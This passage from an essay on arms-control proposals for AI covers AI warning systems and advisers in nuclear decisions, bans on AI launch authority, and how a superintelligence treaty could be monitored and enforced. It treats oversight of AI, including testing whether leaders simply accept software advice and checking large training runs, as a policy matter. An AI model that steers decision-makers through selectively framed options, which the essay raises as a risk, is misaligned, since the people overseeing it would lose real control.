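The draft allows an AI warning system to report an attack, even though the report could be false. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Under the draft, a government could replace an officer in Petrov's role with software as long as a person still ordered any launch. Adding the word "informing" from the 2022 American, British and French promise could address this, but the parties would then have to agree on how much of the analysis people must do.

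The AI adviser is the hardest case. A president with ten minutes to decide might approve whatever the software recommends, and the draft would still count this as a human decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that software may give commanders a menu of options that leaves out better ones. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president already has only minutes, and that a good adviser might help him choose more carefully. A ban on all AI advice could therefore make some decisions worse.

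A complete record of a president's decisions would not show whether he was in control. If he accepted the software's advice in all 200 exercises, the advice might have been good. A government could learn more by secretly inserting ten bad recommendations. If he accepted all ten, human approval would provide little protection. Governments could run this test on themselves, but they are unlikely to show a rival how their president behaves in a nuclear crisis.

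### Acting now or waiting

Verity Harding argued for taking the Outer Space Treaty as a model partly because governments agreed to it when the world was at least as unsafe as it is today, Quartz reports. The treaty's short, firm prohibitions also compare well with vague statements of AI ethics. Zia Khan agreed that rules were needed early but wanted a permanent body to revise them, because the first version would probably be wrong or soon out of date.

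In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) call for restraint before AI becomes part of nuclear planning, since it will be harder to remove afterward. They organized a conference of more than 100 experts in California in April 2026, which led to seven principles, including meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They also want AI companies to take part, because they often understand new abilities before governments do. The superpowers did not need private firms to help write the Outer Space Treaty, but governments today would need their cooperation for most limits on AI models.

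If AI Frontiers is right that leaders do not want to delegate nuclear decisions, they would give up little by banning AI launch authority, but the ban might matter only later, if a government came to want an AI system with that authority.

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that the United States would obey a treaty while China cheated, and that China wants limits because it is behind. They also consider verification almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and plan a cyberattack. These are serious objections to limiting AI in general, but they apply less to launch authority, where the United States would give up something it says it does not want and would gain little from a technical lead.

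The disagreement about superintelligence is largely over whether inspectors could monitor the inputs. Dodge and Hochberg think computing power, skilled engineers and electricity are unsuited to inspections or ceilings. But they also want to slow China by controlling its access to chipmaking tools and other industrial inputs, and some of those controls could help enforce a treaty. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is more optimistic about monitoring large training runs, because data centers and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could require operators to keep records.

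Daley doubts that better technology would settle the matter, because of the trade-off between transparency and security. If governments withheld records to protect their secrets, skeptics would demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying. He compares this with the test-ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides could not agree on how much doubt to accept, and the treaty left out underground tests. Daley also thinks a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to accept any monitoring.

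Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reply that waiting would make monitoring harder. According to an article in Persuasion, building such a system still requires an industrial effort large enough to detect, but better algorithms and chips could remove that requirement within a few years. In July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They acknowledged that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

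Another problem is that any one country outside the treaty could build the system the others had given up. The draft therefore requires parties to assist, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to stop outsiders. The Outer Space Treaty has no comparable requirement. Countries outside the agreement might see such measures as a threat, especially if "reasonable" could include force.

Critics also ask how the ban would end. Defenders answer that the treaty's governing body could change the rules as knowledge improved. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear what conditions should allow governments to relax such limits. Governments are likely to want an answer before they sign, as the United States did in 1991, when it held up the Antarctic mining ban until it had a way to withdraw.
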